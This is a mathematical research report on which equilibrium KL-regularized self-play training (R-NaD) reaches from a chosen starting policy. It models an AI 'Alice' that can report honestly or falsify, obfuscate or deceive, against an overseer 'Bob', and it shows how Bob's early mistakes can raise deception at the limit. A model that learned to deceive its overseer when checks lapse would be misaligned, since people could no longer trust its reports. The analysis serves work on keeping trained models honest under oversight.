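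The equation in step 3 has the form of Pythagoras's theorem, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths. Imre Csiszár, who introduced the name I-projection in 1975, established this geometry for probability distributions. In *The method of Bregman projections in deterministic and stochastic convex feasibility problems*, Kostic and Salzo (2021) give a condition for two policies to have the same closest point in a set defined by linear equations. This happens exactly when the difference of the policies' logarithms is a combination of the equations' coefficients. Alice's equilibrium strategies must earn v against each of Bob's actions, and their probabilities must add up to one. The coefficients of these equations are the columns of A and a row of ones. Each round adds Ay_k/η and a constant to the logarithm of her policy, which is such a combination, so the closest equilibrium stays the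 same from round to round.

Alice's final policy depends only on her own starting reference and the set of her equilibrium strategies. Bob's starting reference and η affect the path the chain takes and how long it takes.

The result also improves on the floor from the previous section, because Bob's start no longer lowers it. If always reporting honestly is one of Alice's equilibrium strategies, the equation gives KL(x*, x∞) ≤ KL(x*, x₀) for that strategy, so her final probability of honesty is at least her starting probability.

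### An inspection game

Suppose Alice keeps a set of accounts and an activity log, and Bob has time to check only one of them. The entries are Alice's payoffs.

| Alice's strategy | Bob checks the accounts | Bob checks the log |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify the log | 2 | −2 |
| Falsify the accounts | −1 | 1 |
| Report honestly | 0 | 0 |

Alice can guarantee herself 0 by reporting honestly, and Bob can hold her to 0 only by checking each record half the time. This is his only equilibrium strategy, and it uses both his actions, so the condition holds. Alice must falsify the accounts exactly twice as often as the log, or Bob could gain by favouring one of the checks. Her equilibrium strategies are (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), in the order of the table, with p anywhere from 0 to 1/3, so she can report honestly with any probability from 0 to 1.

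The chain's memory is easy to see here. Whatever Bob does, if falsifying the log earns u, then falsifying the accounts earns −u/2 and honesty earns 0. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be Alice's three probabilities. A round adds u/η to log x₁, subtracts u/(2η) from log x₂ and leaves log x₃ alone, apart from a constant common to all three. The quantity

x₁x₂²/x₃³

is therefore the same in every round. From a uniform start it equals 1. At the limit it equals 4p³/(1 − 3p)³, so (1 − 3p)/p is the cube root of 4 and p = 1/(3 + 4^(1/3)) ≈ 0.218. Honest play ends at 34.6%. Leal (2026), in *The Curvature Shadow*, derives the same closed form for the maximum-entropy equilibrium of a game with this family of equilibria, which is the equilibrium closest to a uniform start.

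For the start (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the quantity is 0.001/0.512, or 1/512. Then (1 − 3p)/p is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70, so honest play ends at 80.9%. The table gives these two cases and two others, with probabilities in the same order.

| Alice's start | Alice's limit | Honest share, start to limit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.218, 0.436, 0.346) | 33.3% to 34.6% |
| (0.450, 0.450, 0.100) | (0.298, 0.597, 0.105) | 10.0% to 10.5% |
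| (0.100, 0.100, 0.800) | (0.064, 0.127, 0.809) | 80.0% to 80.9% |
| (0.240, 0.010, 0.750) | (0.023, 0.045, 0.932) | 75.0% to 93.2% |

The honest start leaves a large, lasting bias, but the last two rows show that a more honest start does not always lead to a more honest equilibrium. In the last row, Alice almost never falsifies the accounts at the start. At equilibrium, falsifying them must be twice as common as the other lie, and raising its probability far above 1% would move her far from her start in KL divergence. The closest equilibrium therefore has few lies of either kind. A designer comparing two starting references needs to consider the whole distribution as well as the total probability of honest actions.

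The number of honest actions also affects where the chain ends. Suppose Alice can phrase her honest report in two equivalent ways and starts from the uniform policy over the resulting four strategies. The two phrasings stay equally likely and together act as one action with a starting probability of one half. The chain then ends with 51.4% honest play instead of 34.6%. Only the list of strategies has changed, so a uniform reference is not a neutral starting point in this respect.

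Honesty can fall well below its starting value on the way to the limit. Suppose Alice starts at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), Bob starts by checking the accounts 90% of the time, and η = 1. At first, falsifying the log gives Alice a high payoff. Solving the rounds numerically gives honest shares of 68.9%, 66.2%, 73.8% and 79.7% after rounds one to four. As Bob learns to check the log, Alice's honest share rises again and, after a few smaller oscillations, settles at the same 80.9%. A designer who stopped after the second round would wrongly conclude that the honest start was losing its effect.

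### Other learners that keep the closest equilibrium

Step 2 of the proof requires only that the logarithm of Alice's policy changes by multiples of payoff vectors, plus a constant. Ordinary multiplicative weights also has this property, so under the same condition on Bob, the equilibrium strategy closest to Alice's policy stays the same throughout training, although the policy itself does not converge.

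*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves both parts for optimistic multiplicative weights, a variant that does converge. Each update uses the opponent's last policy as a prediction of its next one, and there is no penalty for leaving a reference. The game is symmetric, with two copies of a policy competing to give the response that people prefer. If some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, the closest equilibrium does not change during the run, and the policy converges to it. After an initial period, the remaining error shrinks at least exponentially.

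This is the nearest precedent for the two-player proof above, and its condition is demanding in self-play. Because the opponent is a copy of the learner, every response must appear in some equilibrium, including responses nobody would ever prefer. Chen and colleagues confirm the fast convergence on random matrices built to have many equilibria, with 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for neural networks. They lacked the computing resources to test the method on a large language model.

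A similar result holds with ordinary distance in place of the KL divergence. Bailey (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games*, studies zero-sum games in which each player's strategy can be any list of real numbers, not only probabilities. The players follow continuous-time gradient descent, which moves each strategy in the direction that improves its payoff. Their combined strategies stay at a constant distance from every equilibrium, so they circle without settling. But they circle within a plane, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, that contains only the equilibrium closest to the start, and the time-average of play converges to that equilibrium.

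Both proofs work because the updates are at right angles to the directions in which the equilibria differ. Gradient descent adds payoff vectors to the strategy itself, whereas the KL chain adds them to the strategy's logarithm. Bailey needs no condition on the opponent because, when strategies are unconstrained, every equilibrium makes every player indifferent among all options. Bailey notes that the analysis carries over to probability vectors if some equilibrium uses every action, but the path must also stay clear of the boundary, beyond which a probability would be negative.

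The answer differs between the two kinds of closeness. Suppose both players in the inspection game follow the gradient, adjusted so that probabilities still sum to one, and Bob starts with equal checks. Alice's average honesty then converges to 35.7% from a uniform start and 80.7% from (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), compared with 34.6% and 80.9% for the KL chain. These gaps are small, but which equilibrium an honest start leads to depends partly on the learning rule.

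Bailey also recalls that almost every two-player zero-sum game has just one equilibrium, so payoffs drawn at random practically never produce more than one. The games above have several because of their structure, such as a safe action worth exactly the value of the game. With three or more players, multiple equilibria can be typical. In Bailey's unrestricted games, a zero-sum game never has a unique equilibrium if the players' strategies contain an odd number of entries in total.

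### Leal's conjecture

In June 2026 Leal conjectured that in any two-player zero-sum game, R-NaD with initial reference ρ₀ converges to the equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from ρ₀ (Conjecture 1). From a uniform reference, this is the maximum-entropy equilibrium, the one that spreads its probability most evenly. Leal supported the conjecture with experiments but called it unproven. A month later, *The Curvature Shadow* still treated it as a conjecture. In September Leal tested it with other references and found that it holds approximately.

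The proof above establishes the conjecture for matrix games in which both players have full-support equilibrium strategies, provided that the rounds are exact. If only Bob has such a strategy, the proof establishes Alice's half of the conjecture, and the whole conjecture holds if Bob has no other equilibrium strategy, as in the inspection game. The starting reference can be any full-support policy. Yu and colleagues had already shown that the chain converges to some equilibrium if an interior one exists, and the proof above shows which one.

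Leal suggests that the conjecture is to be expected for matrix games, because such a game can be written as a linear program and a vanishing entropy penalty is known to select the maximum-entropy solution of a linear program. That reasoning is sound for a fixed reference with a shrinking penalty, but it does not by itself cover a chain of replaced references, which accumulates responses to Bob's earlier policies. Leal recognizes that for non-uniform references the limit may reflect the path of the references, but argues that a uniform start avoids this problem. The proof depends instead on whether Bob has a full-support equilibrium strategy. If he does, the path has no effect on Alice's limit from any start; if he does not, step 1 fails for every start, including the uniform one.

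Leal's largest test could not have revealed this. It used 180 random games, each made from a two-by-two game with a single mixed equilibrium and between one and three safe actions for the first player. In every game, the second player's only equilibrium strategy uses both actions, so the condition is always met. R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all 162 games that Leal used for the comparison with another solver, as the proof implies for exact rounds.

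The proof does not cover Kuhn poker, both because R-NaD penalises each decision separately in that game and because some moves, such as folding the best card, appear in no equilibrium. In Leal's runs from a uniform start, the bluffing rate that R-NaD converges to changes with η, which cannot happen where the proof applies.

The debate table does not meet the condition either, because Bob's only equilibrium strategy is to challenge every time. Alice's limit there depends on Bob's early policies and can be less honest than the closest equilibrium.

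## When do the replacements pull the limit away from the closest equilibrium?

The proof that the chain ends at Alice's closest equilibrium strategy requires Bob to have an equilibrium strategy that uses all his actions. If some of Bob's actions appear in no equilibrium, the chain can end elsewhere, because Bob still plays those actions early on and his mistakes can reward deception more than honesty. This can happen even in a game where each player has only two actions.

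### A two-by-two counterexample

Bob can check Alice's answer or skip the check. The entries are Alice's payoffs.

| Alice's strategy | Bob checks | Bob skips |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answer | 0 | 2 |
| Honest answer | 0 | 1 |

Bob wants Alice's payoff to be small, so checking is better for him whatever she does. He therefore always checks in every equilibrium, and Alice can then mix her two answers in any proportion. This makes her starting policy its own closest equilibrium strategy, so if the closest-equilibrium rule held, the limit would be her starting policy.

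Let p be Alice's probability of deception and u = p/(1 − p) its odds. Let w be Bob's probability of skipping and r = w/(1 − w) its odds. The round formula becomes

u′ = u exp(w′/η)

r′ = r exp(−(1 + p′)/η).

Solving these equations numerically with η = 1 and Bob starting at 50:50 gives two chains, one from a 50% deceptive start and one from a 90% honest start.

| Round | Alice deceptive (first chain) | Bob skips (first chain) | Alice honest (second chain) | Bob skips (second chain) |
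|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 54.4% | 17.6% | 87.6% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 4.3% | 86.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 0.9% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 55.7% | 0.2% | 86.0% | 1.1% |
| Limit | 55.8% | 0% | 85.9% | 0% |

As long as Bob sometimes skips the check, deception earns Alice w more than honesty, and each round multiplies the odds of deception by exp(w′/η). Later rounds don't reverse this increase, because deception and honesty earn her the same once Bob always checks.

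The odds of deception grow by 47% in the second chain, which has the honest start, and by 26% in the first. Skipping lowers Bob's payoff by 1 + p, which is a smaller loss when Alice is mostly honest, so he takes longer to stop skipping.

A larger penalty weight leads to a larger total shift.

| Penalty weight η | Final deception, from 50% | Final honesty, from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50.2% | 89.6% |
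| 1 | 55.8% | 85.9% |
| Growing without bound | 61.0% | 83.0% |

When η is small, Bob corrects almost all of his error in the first round. Both players' new policies must solve the round together, so Alice responds to the corrected Bob. When η is large, she plays many rounds against a Bob who still makes mistakes.

The last row has an exact solution. When the moves are tiny, the chain follows a smooth path along which (1 + p) d log u = −w d log r. Substituting p = u/(1 + u) and w = r/(1 + r) and integrating shows that u(1 + u)(1 + r) stays constant. At the 50:50 start, u = r = 1, so this constant is 4. At the end r = 0, so u(1 + u) = 4, which gives u = (√17 − 1)/2 ≈ 1.56 and p ≈ 61.0%.

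### The correction formula

The same bookkeeping works in any two-player zero-sum matrix game. Call an action of Bob's unused if no equilibrium gives it positive probability, and let Y_b be the total probability that unused action b receives over all rounds of the chain. Suppose two of Alice's actions, a and a′, earn the same against every action that Bob does use in some equilibrium. In the formula for K rounds, those actions of Bob's then drop out of the difference between a and a′, leaving

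change in log(x(a)/x(a′)) = (1/η) · sum over unused b of Y_b (A(a,b) − A(a′,b)).

In the two-by-two game, the payoff difference is 1 and Bob's probabilities of skipping sum to 0.231 when η = 1. The odds of deception therefore grow by a factor of e^0.231 ≈ 1.26, as in the table.

Other games, such as the inspection game, tie Alice's actions together in more complicated ways. There the correction applies to her whole starting policy. Define a corrected start by

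x̃₀(a) ∝ x₀(a) exp((1/η) · sum over unused b of Y_b A(a,b)).

Alice's limit is the equilibrium strategy closest to x̃₀ rather than to x₀. The proof averages the K-round formula over any of her equilibrium strategies x*. Against Bob's used actions, x* earns exactly the value of the game, so their contribution is the same for every x*. The contribution of the unused actions does depend on x*, and replacing x₀ with x̃₀ accounts for it. The rest of the earlier proof is unchanged. If Bob has no unused actions, x̃₀ equals x₀ and the original rule applies.

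The shift is always finite, because the convergence argument bounds the total probability of bad actions by a multiple of η, and the correction divides that total by η. In the two-by-two game, the equilibrium in which Alice keeps her 50:50 mix and Bob always checks has a divergence of log 2 from the start. Each round reduces this divergence by at least 1.5w′/η, so the sum of w′/η over all rounds is at most (log 2)/1.5 ≈ 0.462. This limits deception to 61.4% for any η, close to the exact maximum of 61.0%.

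The shift can also favour honesty. Suppose Bob's mistake is to raise a groundless objection. An honest Alice refutes it and gets a payoff of 2, while a deceptive Alice refutes it less well and gets 1. This swaps the two rows, and the 50:50 start ends 55.8% honest. If Bob has several unused actions, some may favour honesty and others deception, and their effects can partly cancel.

A designer therefore needs to run the chain to find the size of the shift, but can sometimes tell its direction from the payoffs. If honesty earns at least as much as deception against each action the opponent doesn't use, and the same as deception against the actions the opponent does use, the odds of honesty relative to deception never fall.

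### How much honesty the debate table loses

In the debate table from the start of the report, Bob's unused action is letting an answer pass. It gives the obfuscated lie a payoff of 1 and the honest answer a payoff of 0, so the shift always favours obfuscation. The next table gives the limits for η = 1. As before, each start puts 0.90 on the named strategy and 0.05 on each of the others.

| Alice's start | Bob's first probability of challenging | Honesty at the closest equilibrium | Honesty in the limit |
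|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 94.7% | 58.9% |
| Honest | 0.99 | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Obfuscating | 0.50 | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Obfuscating | 0.99 | 5.3% | 5.2% |

The honest start leaves a lasting bias in both cases, even when Bob begins by challenging with probability 0.50, where the guaranteed ranges overlapped. In that case, though, the probability of honesty falls by more than a third from its starting value. Bob's probabilities of letting an answer pass add up to 2.53 over the chain, which multiplies the odds of obfuscation against honesty by e^2.53, or about 12.6.

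The loss is much larger than in the two-by-two game because Bob gives up no payoff by letting an honest answer pass. He has only Alice's lies to learn from, and they are rare at first. For the same reason, a more honest start for Alice doesn't help. If she begins 99% honest, with 0.5% on each kind of lie, and Bob again challenges half the time, she ends about 58% honest, slightly less than when she begins 90% honest. Bob takes longer to learn, and the probability of the obfuscated lie grows in the meantime. In this game, training Bob to challenge reliably before the chain starts protects honesty far better than making Alice's reference more honest.

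### What is left of Conjecture 1

Leal's Conjecture 1 is that the limit is always the equilibrium closest to the first reference. The two-by-two game refutes this for exact rounds with a fixed η. The conjecture fails even when both players start from a uniform 50:50 reference, with Alice ending at 55.8%. Her final policy has 99.0% of the maximum entropy, so a test that measured only entropy would barely detect the shift.

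This shift could not have appeared in the 180 random games that Leal tested or the four matrix games that Leal defines in *The Curvature Shadow*, because in each of these games the opponent has an equilibrium strategy that uses every action.

When the opponent does have unused actions, Alice's limit depends on more than her own reference, including where the opponent starts. In the two-by-two game with η = 1, if Alice starts 90% honest, she ends 89.5% honest when Bob starts by skipping 10% of checks, 85.9% when he skips half, and 68.5% when he skips 90%.

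The order of the penalty weights also affects the limit. From the 50% deceptive start with Bob at 50:50, one round with η = 0.25 followed by rounds with η = 1 ends at 50.3% deception. One round with η = 1 followed by rounds with η = 0.25 ends at 54.4%, because Bob makes most of his mistakes in the first round.

In matrix games, keeping the reference fixed and letting the weight η go to zero causes no such shift, as the previous section showed, but η may have to be very small. In the debate table with the honest start and Bob at 0.50, a single round from the first reference gives 81.8% honesty at η = 0.1 and 93.7% at η = 0.01, approaching 94.7% as η goes to zero. Ordinary learners tend to cycle at such low weights.

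A weaker version of the conjecture does hold. If the first round's weight η is small enough, the chain ends as near as one likes to ẑ, the equilibrium closest to the start. As that η goes to zero, the first round's solution z₁ approaches ẑ, and KL(ẑ, z₁) goes to zero. Later rounds never increase the divergence of an equilibrium from the reference, so KL(ẑ, limit) is at most KL(ẑ, z₁), whatever weights those rounds use. In the debate table, one exact round at η = 0.01 followed by rounds at η = 1 ends at about 94% honesty, compared with 58.9% when every round uses η = 1.

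### Sequential games

In a sequential game, a policy gives probabilities for the moves at each decision, meaning each situation the player can tell apart from the others. The penalty is a weighted sum of the KL divergences at these decisions, and the designer must choose the weights. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, distinguish two weightings. A dilated penalty weights each decision by the probability that the player's own earlier moves allow play to reach it. A bidilated penalty also multiplies by the probability that the opponent's moves and chance lead there, so each decision's weight is the probability that it occurs in play.

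The results for matrix games still hold under the dilated penalty. A complete plan lists the player's choice at every decision that the plan's earlier choices leave reachable.

1. A policy gives each plan a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the plan's choices. Taking logarithms and averaging over plans shows that the KL divergence between two policies' distributions over plans equals the sum of the local divergences, each weighted by the player's own probability of reaching the decision.
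2. A round multiplies each plan's probability by exp(payoff/η). A plan's payoff against a fixed opponent is a sum over the endings that the plan allows. If players remember their own past moves, the new distribution again splits into separate choices at each decision.

The chain with this penalty is therefore equivalent to the matrix-game chain over complete plans. The convergence proof, the closest-equilibrium rule and the correction formula all carry over, with plans in place of actions. For two-player zero-sum games with exact rounds and a penalty that counts each decision once, this extends the convergence result to equilibria that leave moves unused, which Perolat and colleagues had conjectured.

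Practical algorithms rarely use this penalty. Estimating it from sampled games requires dividing by the probability, sometimes tiny, that the opponent lets play reach a decision. Perolat and colleagues use the division in their convergence theorem for the chain but also give a version without it, which suits sampling better. Liu and colleagues designed the bidilated penalty to avoid the same problem. They prove that their learner comes close to the equilibrium of the penalised game at some point in training, but that result does not determine where a chain of replaced references would end.

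The choice of weighting can change which equilibrium the chain selects. Suppose Alice can withhold a finding, which ends the game with a payoff of 0, or disclose it to Bob. Bob can then investigate, which also gives a payoff of 0, or ignore it, which gives Alice a payoff of 1. In every equilibrium Bob investigates, and Alice may disclose with any probability. If both players start at 50:50, the closest equilibrium has Alice disclosing half the time. With exact rounds, three versions of the penalty give these limits for her probability of disclosing.

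| Penalty | η near 0 | η = 0.25 | η = 1 | η growing without bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated | 50.0% | 59.6% | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| Bidilated, paid to the opponent | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Bidilated, not paid to the opponent | 50.0% | 51.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |

The second row is R-NaD's reward rule, in which each player receives what the other pays. Bob pays for moving away from his reference only if Alice discloses, so disclosing brings her his payment as well as the benefit of his mistakes. If w is his reference probability of ignoring the finding, solving his decision shows that the round multiplies her odds of disclosing by

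1/(1 − w + w exp(−1/η)) = (1 − w′)/(1 − w).

Over the whole chain, the intermediate terms cancel and leave a factor of 1/(1 − w₀), where w₀ is Bob's starting probability of ignoring. With w₀ = 0.5, her odds double for any η, so she ends at a probability of two thirds.

Making the first weight very small therefore does not solve the problem here. A fixed reference with η going to zero also gives 66.7%, because Bob's penalty shrinks in proportion to Alice's and never becomes negligible by comparison. In matrix games the opponent's penalty does not depend on Alice's choice, so this problem cannot arise.

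The third row corresponds to the objective in NashPG, where Yu and colleagues subtract only the player's own penalty and weight it by how often each decision occurs under both policies, which they describe as a heuristic. Bob's learning no longer slows when Alice rarely discloses, because his loss from ignoring a finding and his penalty both scale with her probability of disclosing. But his early mistakes still shift her policy.

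The meaning of "closest" also depends on how decisions are weighted. *The Curvature Shadow* counts every decision equally, whereas Leal's September experiments weight decisions by how often play reaches them. If we measure distance in the disclosure game by adding both players' divergences with bidilated weights, Alice discloses only a third of the time in the closest equilibrium, because this measure penalizes Bob's divergence. R-NaD's reward rule adds Bob's divergence to Alice's reward, which pushes her in the opposite direction.

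Kuhn poker is the one game in Leal's July tests where R-NaD misses the maximum-entropy equilibrium, and Leal hypothesizes that the weighting of decisions is the cause. Moves that no equilibrium uses could also be the cause, since they shift the limit even in a two-by-two game with no sequence of moves. Leal's tests can't separate the two explanations because Kuhn poker is both the only sequential game in the set and the only one where the opponent has such unused moves. Testing a sequential game whose opponent has a full-support equilibrium strategy would isolate the effect of the weighting, and testing Kuhn poker with a dilated penalty would isolate the effect of unused moves.

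For bidilated penalties, there is still no general proof of which equilibrium the chain selects, or that it converges when every equilibrium leaves some moves unused. The earlier proof fails because the opponent's probability of reaching a decision cancels out of the local update, so Alice's updates, summed over rounds, are no longer her payoffs against Bob's summed policies. Even if Bob has an equilibrium strategy that uses every move, the proof can no longer show that all of Alice's equilibrium strategies earn the same total. This affects games in which an equilibrium links Alice's choices at several decisions, as Kuhn poker links bluffing with the worst card to betting with the best.

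## What have experiments with different starting references found?

The most direct evidence comes from three studies that Luis Leal, an independent researcher, published in June, July and September 2026. In each, Leal ran R-NaD on games whose equilibria are all known and recorded which equilibrium the chain reached. The games are small enough for a personal computer, and none of them is about honesty. The closest counterpart to a false report in these games is the bluff in Kuhn poker, where a player bets on the worst card as if it were a good one.

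### Uniform starts

The June study compares R-NaD with other solvers on five matrix games and Kuhn poker. Leal computes every payoff exactly, so the results have no sampling error. From a uniform start, R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all five matrix games. One of these games has the same family of equilibria as the inspection game, (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), and the chain ended at p = 0.218, as the closed form predicts. In another, the equilibria fill a two-dimensional region, and the chain ended at (0.162, 0.257), close to the maximum-entropy point of (0.161, 0.256).

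Leal then generated the 180 random matrix games. R-NaD cycled in about half of them with a fixed learning step, but converged in all of them once Leal scaled the step to each game's payoffs. The comparison solver, CFR+, a standard poker method that averages its past strategies, converged in 162 games. In all 162, R-NaD ended within 0.0006 of the maximum-entropy equilibrium, while CFR+ ended at lower entropy in 94%. More training did not close the gap. In the game with the inspection family, CFR+ moved from 0.272 to 0.283 as Leal raised iterations from 2,000 to 200,000.

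Which equilibrium is reached therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the starting point. For R-NaD, these matrix games confirm the closest-equilibrium rule only where it is already proved, and the proof does not cover Kuhn poker.

### Kuhn poker and its family of equilibria

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts 1 into the pot and receives one card. The first player bets 1 or checks. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player checks or bets. If both check, the higher card wins. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds.

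Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) set out the equilibria in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*. Let c be the probability that the first player bluffs by betting with a jack. In equilibrium, c can be anything from 0 to 1/3, and the first player bets with a king with probability 3c and calls with a queen with probability 1/3 + c. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing with a jack a third of the time after a check and calling a bet with a queen a third of the time.

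The factor of three comes from the second player's decision when holding a queen and facing a bet. Compared with folding, calling gains 3 against a jack and loses 1 against a king, so the two options are equal only if the first player bets kings three times as often as jacks. The first player must also call with a queen more often as c rises, to keep the second player indifferent about bluffing.

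In all of these equilibria, the first player loses 1/18 per hand against any opponent who avoids moves that are never better than some alternative, even one who bluffs or calls at the wrong rate. Hoehn and colleagues found that the equilibria in which the first player bets kings often, and so bluffs often, reveal such an opponent's habits faster.

### Biased starts in Kuhn poker

From a uniform start, Leal's chain ended at a bluffing rate of 0.180. When Leal varied the first reference's probability of betting from 0.1 to 0.9, the final bluffing rate ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. Exploitability was zero every time, so each chain had reached an equilibrium. The July study adds ten chains with random starts, which ended at rates between 0.057 and 0.258. In this game, then, the final bluffing rate depends on the starting reference.

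As the first reference leaned further towards betting, the final bluffing rate rose and then fell, while the rate at the equilibrium closest to that reference rose throughout. So a first reference that bluffs more can lead to an equilibrium that bluffs less. Leal attributes this to the path of the references. The correction formula suggests a more specific reason, which applies if the lean towards betting covers the second player's decisions too. The lean then makes that player's early mistakes more frequent, and some of those mistakes discourage bluffing.

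### The gap between 0.180 and 0.201

The chain also misses its target when it starts from the uniform reference. The maximum-entropy equilibrium of Kuhn poker has a bluffing rate of 0.201, counting every decision equally, and the chain ends at 0.180. To test whether this gap is a permanent bias, Leal reran the chain with 15 penalty weights in the July study. The table gives six of them.

| Penalty weight η | Final bluffing rate | Gap from 0.201 |
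|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.179 | 0.022 |
| 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.021 |
| 0.30 | 0.184 | 0.017 |
| 0.18 | 0.189 | 0.012 |
| 0.15 | 0.189 | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | cycles | none |

The gap roughly halves as the penalty weight falls from 0.80 to 0.18. At 0.10 the penalty is too weak to stabilise learning, and the policy cycles with an exploitability of 0.11.

Leal concludes that the chain aims at the maximum-entropy equilibrium and stops slightly short of it. The entropy at the end is 99.7% of the maximum. Because entropy changes little near its peak, a small shortfall in entropy corresponds to a visible difference in bluffing. If δ is the shortfall and κ the curvature of the entropy at its peak, then

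gap ≈ √(2δ/κ).

With δ = 0.00083 and κ = 4.01, the formula gives 0.0204, and the measured gap is 0.0205. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leal calculates δ from the point where the chain ended, so the formula holds for any nearby point on the family, however the chain got there. The table is the evidence that the shortfall can be removed, since the gap in it keeps shrinking until learning breaks down.

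### What causes the shortfall?

The previous section gave two possible causes. One is the weighting of decisions, which is Leal's hypothesis. The other is payoffs earned against moves that are not played in any equilibrium, such as the second player's bet with a queen after a check.

Deleting every move that no equilibrium uses and running the chain again can separate these explanations. Hoehn and colleagues draw this smaller game. The first player chooses only whether to bet with a jack, whether to call with a queen and whether to bet with a king, and the second player chooses only whether to bluff with a jack and whether to call with a queen. Every remaining move appears in some equilibrium, but decisions still come up at different rates. If the gap remains, the weighting causes it.

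The smaller game is simple enough to work out here. Let s be the second player's new probability of bluffing with a jack and t the new probability of calling with a queen. Under Leal's update, a solved round changes the logarithm of the first player's odds by these amounts, each divided by η:

- betting a jack: (1 − 3t)/2
- calling with a queen: (3s − 1)/(1 + s)
- betting a king: (t − s)/2

The 1 + s appears because the update averages the queen's payoff only over deals in which a bet arrives. A dilated penalty, which weights a decision only by the player's own earlier moves, would replace the 1 + s with 2. The first change plus the second plus three times the third would then be exactly zero. From a uniform start, the same combination of log-odds would stay at zero, and the only equilibrium where it is zero has a bluffing rate of 0.201.

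With 1 + s in place, the combination drifts slightly. Solving the rounds numerically shows how much the drift matters, and the same calculation for the full game reproduces Leal's result.

| Game, from a uniform start with η = 0.5 | Final bluffing rate |
|---|---|
| Full Kuhn poker, Leal's update | 0.180 |
| Unused moves deleted, Leal's update | 0.201 |
| Unused moves deleted, dilated penalty | 0.201 |

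At this penalty weight, the gap comes from the unused moves. Deleting them removes the gap, while the weighting alone shifts the result by less than 0.001.

The largest contribution comes from the second player betting a queen after a check. A first player who checks a king can call that bet and win 2 instead of 1, so checking kings wins more than it should while the mistake lasts. The probabilities of this bet add up to about 0.84 over the chain. With η = 0.5, this mistake alone multiplies the first player's odds of betting a king by e^(−0.84), or 0.43, although other early mistakes offset part of the effect. The bluffing rate falls too, because bluffs must settle at a third of king bets.

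The closest-equilibrium rule also fails when closeness is measured with different weights. With the weights from Leal's September study, the closest equilibrium to the uniform start has a bluffing rate of 0.216. Weighting by the player's own moves alone gives 0.254. Both are further from 0.180 than the original 0.201.

As Leal says, a smaller penalty weight shrinks the gap, because the second player then corrects more of the mistakes in the first round. But the gap is small in Kuhn poker because the early mistakes partly cancel out. In the debate table, the only early mistake favours obfuscation, and the same mechanism lowered an honest start from 90% to 59%.

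### Starting at a chosen equilibrium

In the September study, Leal tested whether a designer can choose the equilibrium by choosing the first reference. Leal used five games with one-parameter families of equilibria, including Kuhn poker, and a sixth with a two-parameter family. For each of the five, Leal picked nine target equilibria, used each as the first reference, and trained with repeated replacement under 20 random seeds. The solver differs from the earlier ones. At every step, it computes the exact update and then fits a policy to it with a few steps of Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks.

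The chains ended an average of 0.007 from the requested value, with a median exploitability of 0.00005. Yu and colleagues prove that exact rounds never move a reference that is already an equilibrium, so the 0.007 measures only the solver's imprecision and is not strong evidence that the start persists. The recipe also requires knowing in advance an equilibrium with the desired behaviour, which designers of a large oversight game usually won't know.

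Three other runs in Kuhn poker come closer to the situation of a designer with an honest reference.

| First reference | Bluffing rate at the closest equilibrium | Final bluffing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.216 | 0.183 |
| Equilibrium with a rate of 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| General lean towards the safe action | 0.029 | 0.115 |

The last row is the most informative for honesty, because an honest reference would probably be a policy that generally leans towards truthful actions, and would rarely be an exact equilibrium. The cautious start had a lasting effect, and the chain ended with much less bluffing than it did from the uniform start. But the final bluffing rate was four times the rate at the closest equilibrium, so a designer who relied on the closest-equilibrium rule would have expected far more caution than training produced.

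### Frequent replacement and a separate initial policy

Leal also tested whether replacing the reference more often reduces the influence of the starting reference. In Kuhn poker, one chain started at a bluffing rate of 0.03 and another at 0.30. Leal replaced the reference every 160, 80, 40, 20 or 10 steps in runs of 1,200 steps. With a replacement every 10 steps, or about 120 in total, the chains ended at 0.069 and 0.318. The difference between them was 0.249, compared with 0.270 when the reference stayed fixed.

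The low start more than doubled its bluffing rate, which would matter if bluffs were lies. The high start moved slightly further from the maximum-entropy equilibrium, so the starts do not generally drift towards it. Solving each round exactly would have left both starts in place, so the solver must cause the drift. One likely source is that the policy begins near uniform, away from the reference. If the first replacement comes after ten steps, it copies a policy that may not have reached the reference yet.

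In a second control, run in September, Leal started the policy and the reference at different values. The initial policy had also served as the first reference in the earlier studies, so either could have determined the outcome. Training ended at 0.300 when the policy started at 0.05 and the reference at 0.30, and at 0.050 when the two were swapped. The theory predicts this for rounds that run long enough, because each penalised game has one solution and the learner reaches it from any starting point. Fine-tuning a model to be honest therefore has no lasting effect on the chain if the penalty still uses another policy as its reference.

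### Small neural networks

In large games, a network has to share its parameters across many situations, and this might change which equilibrium it reaches. Leal repeated the experiments on the nine Kuhn poker targets with a lookup table, a small ordinary network of 770 parameters and an attention network of 490 parameters, each with 30 seeds. Attention is the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of their input.

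The table and the ordinary network gave equivalent results at all nine targets, to within 0.03. The attention network differed by up to 0.043 and tended to end too low for low and middle targets and too high near the upper end. But it also had fewer parameters and a smaller learning rate. When Leal matched both, the average difference from the ordinary network almost disappeared, and the largest difference at any target was 0.018, too small to be statistically significant.

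The attention network's results still varied more between seeds, with a spread about 1.6 times as large. An honest start would then have the same effect on average, but its effect in any single training run would be harder to predict. But these networks are tiny and learn from exact payoffs, so their results are weak evidence about a language model that learns from sampled debates.

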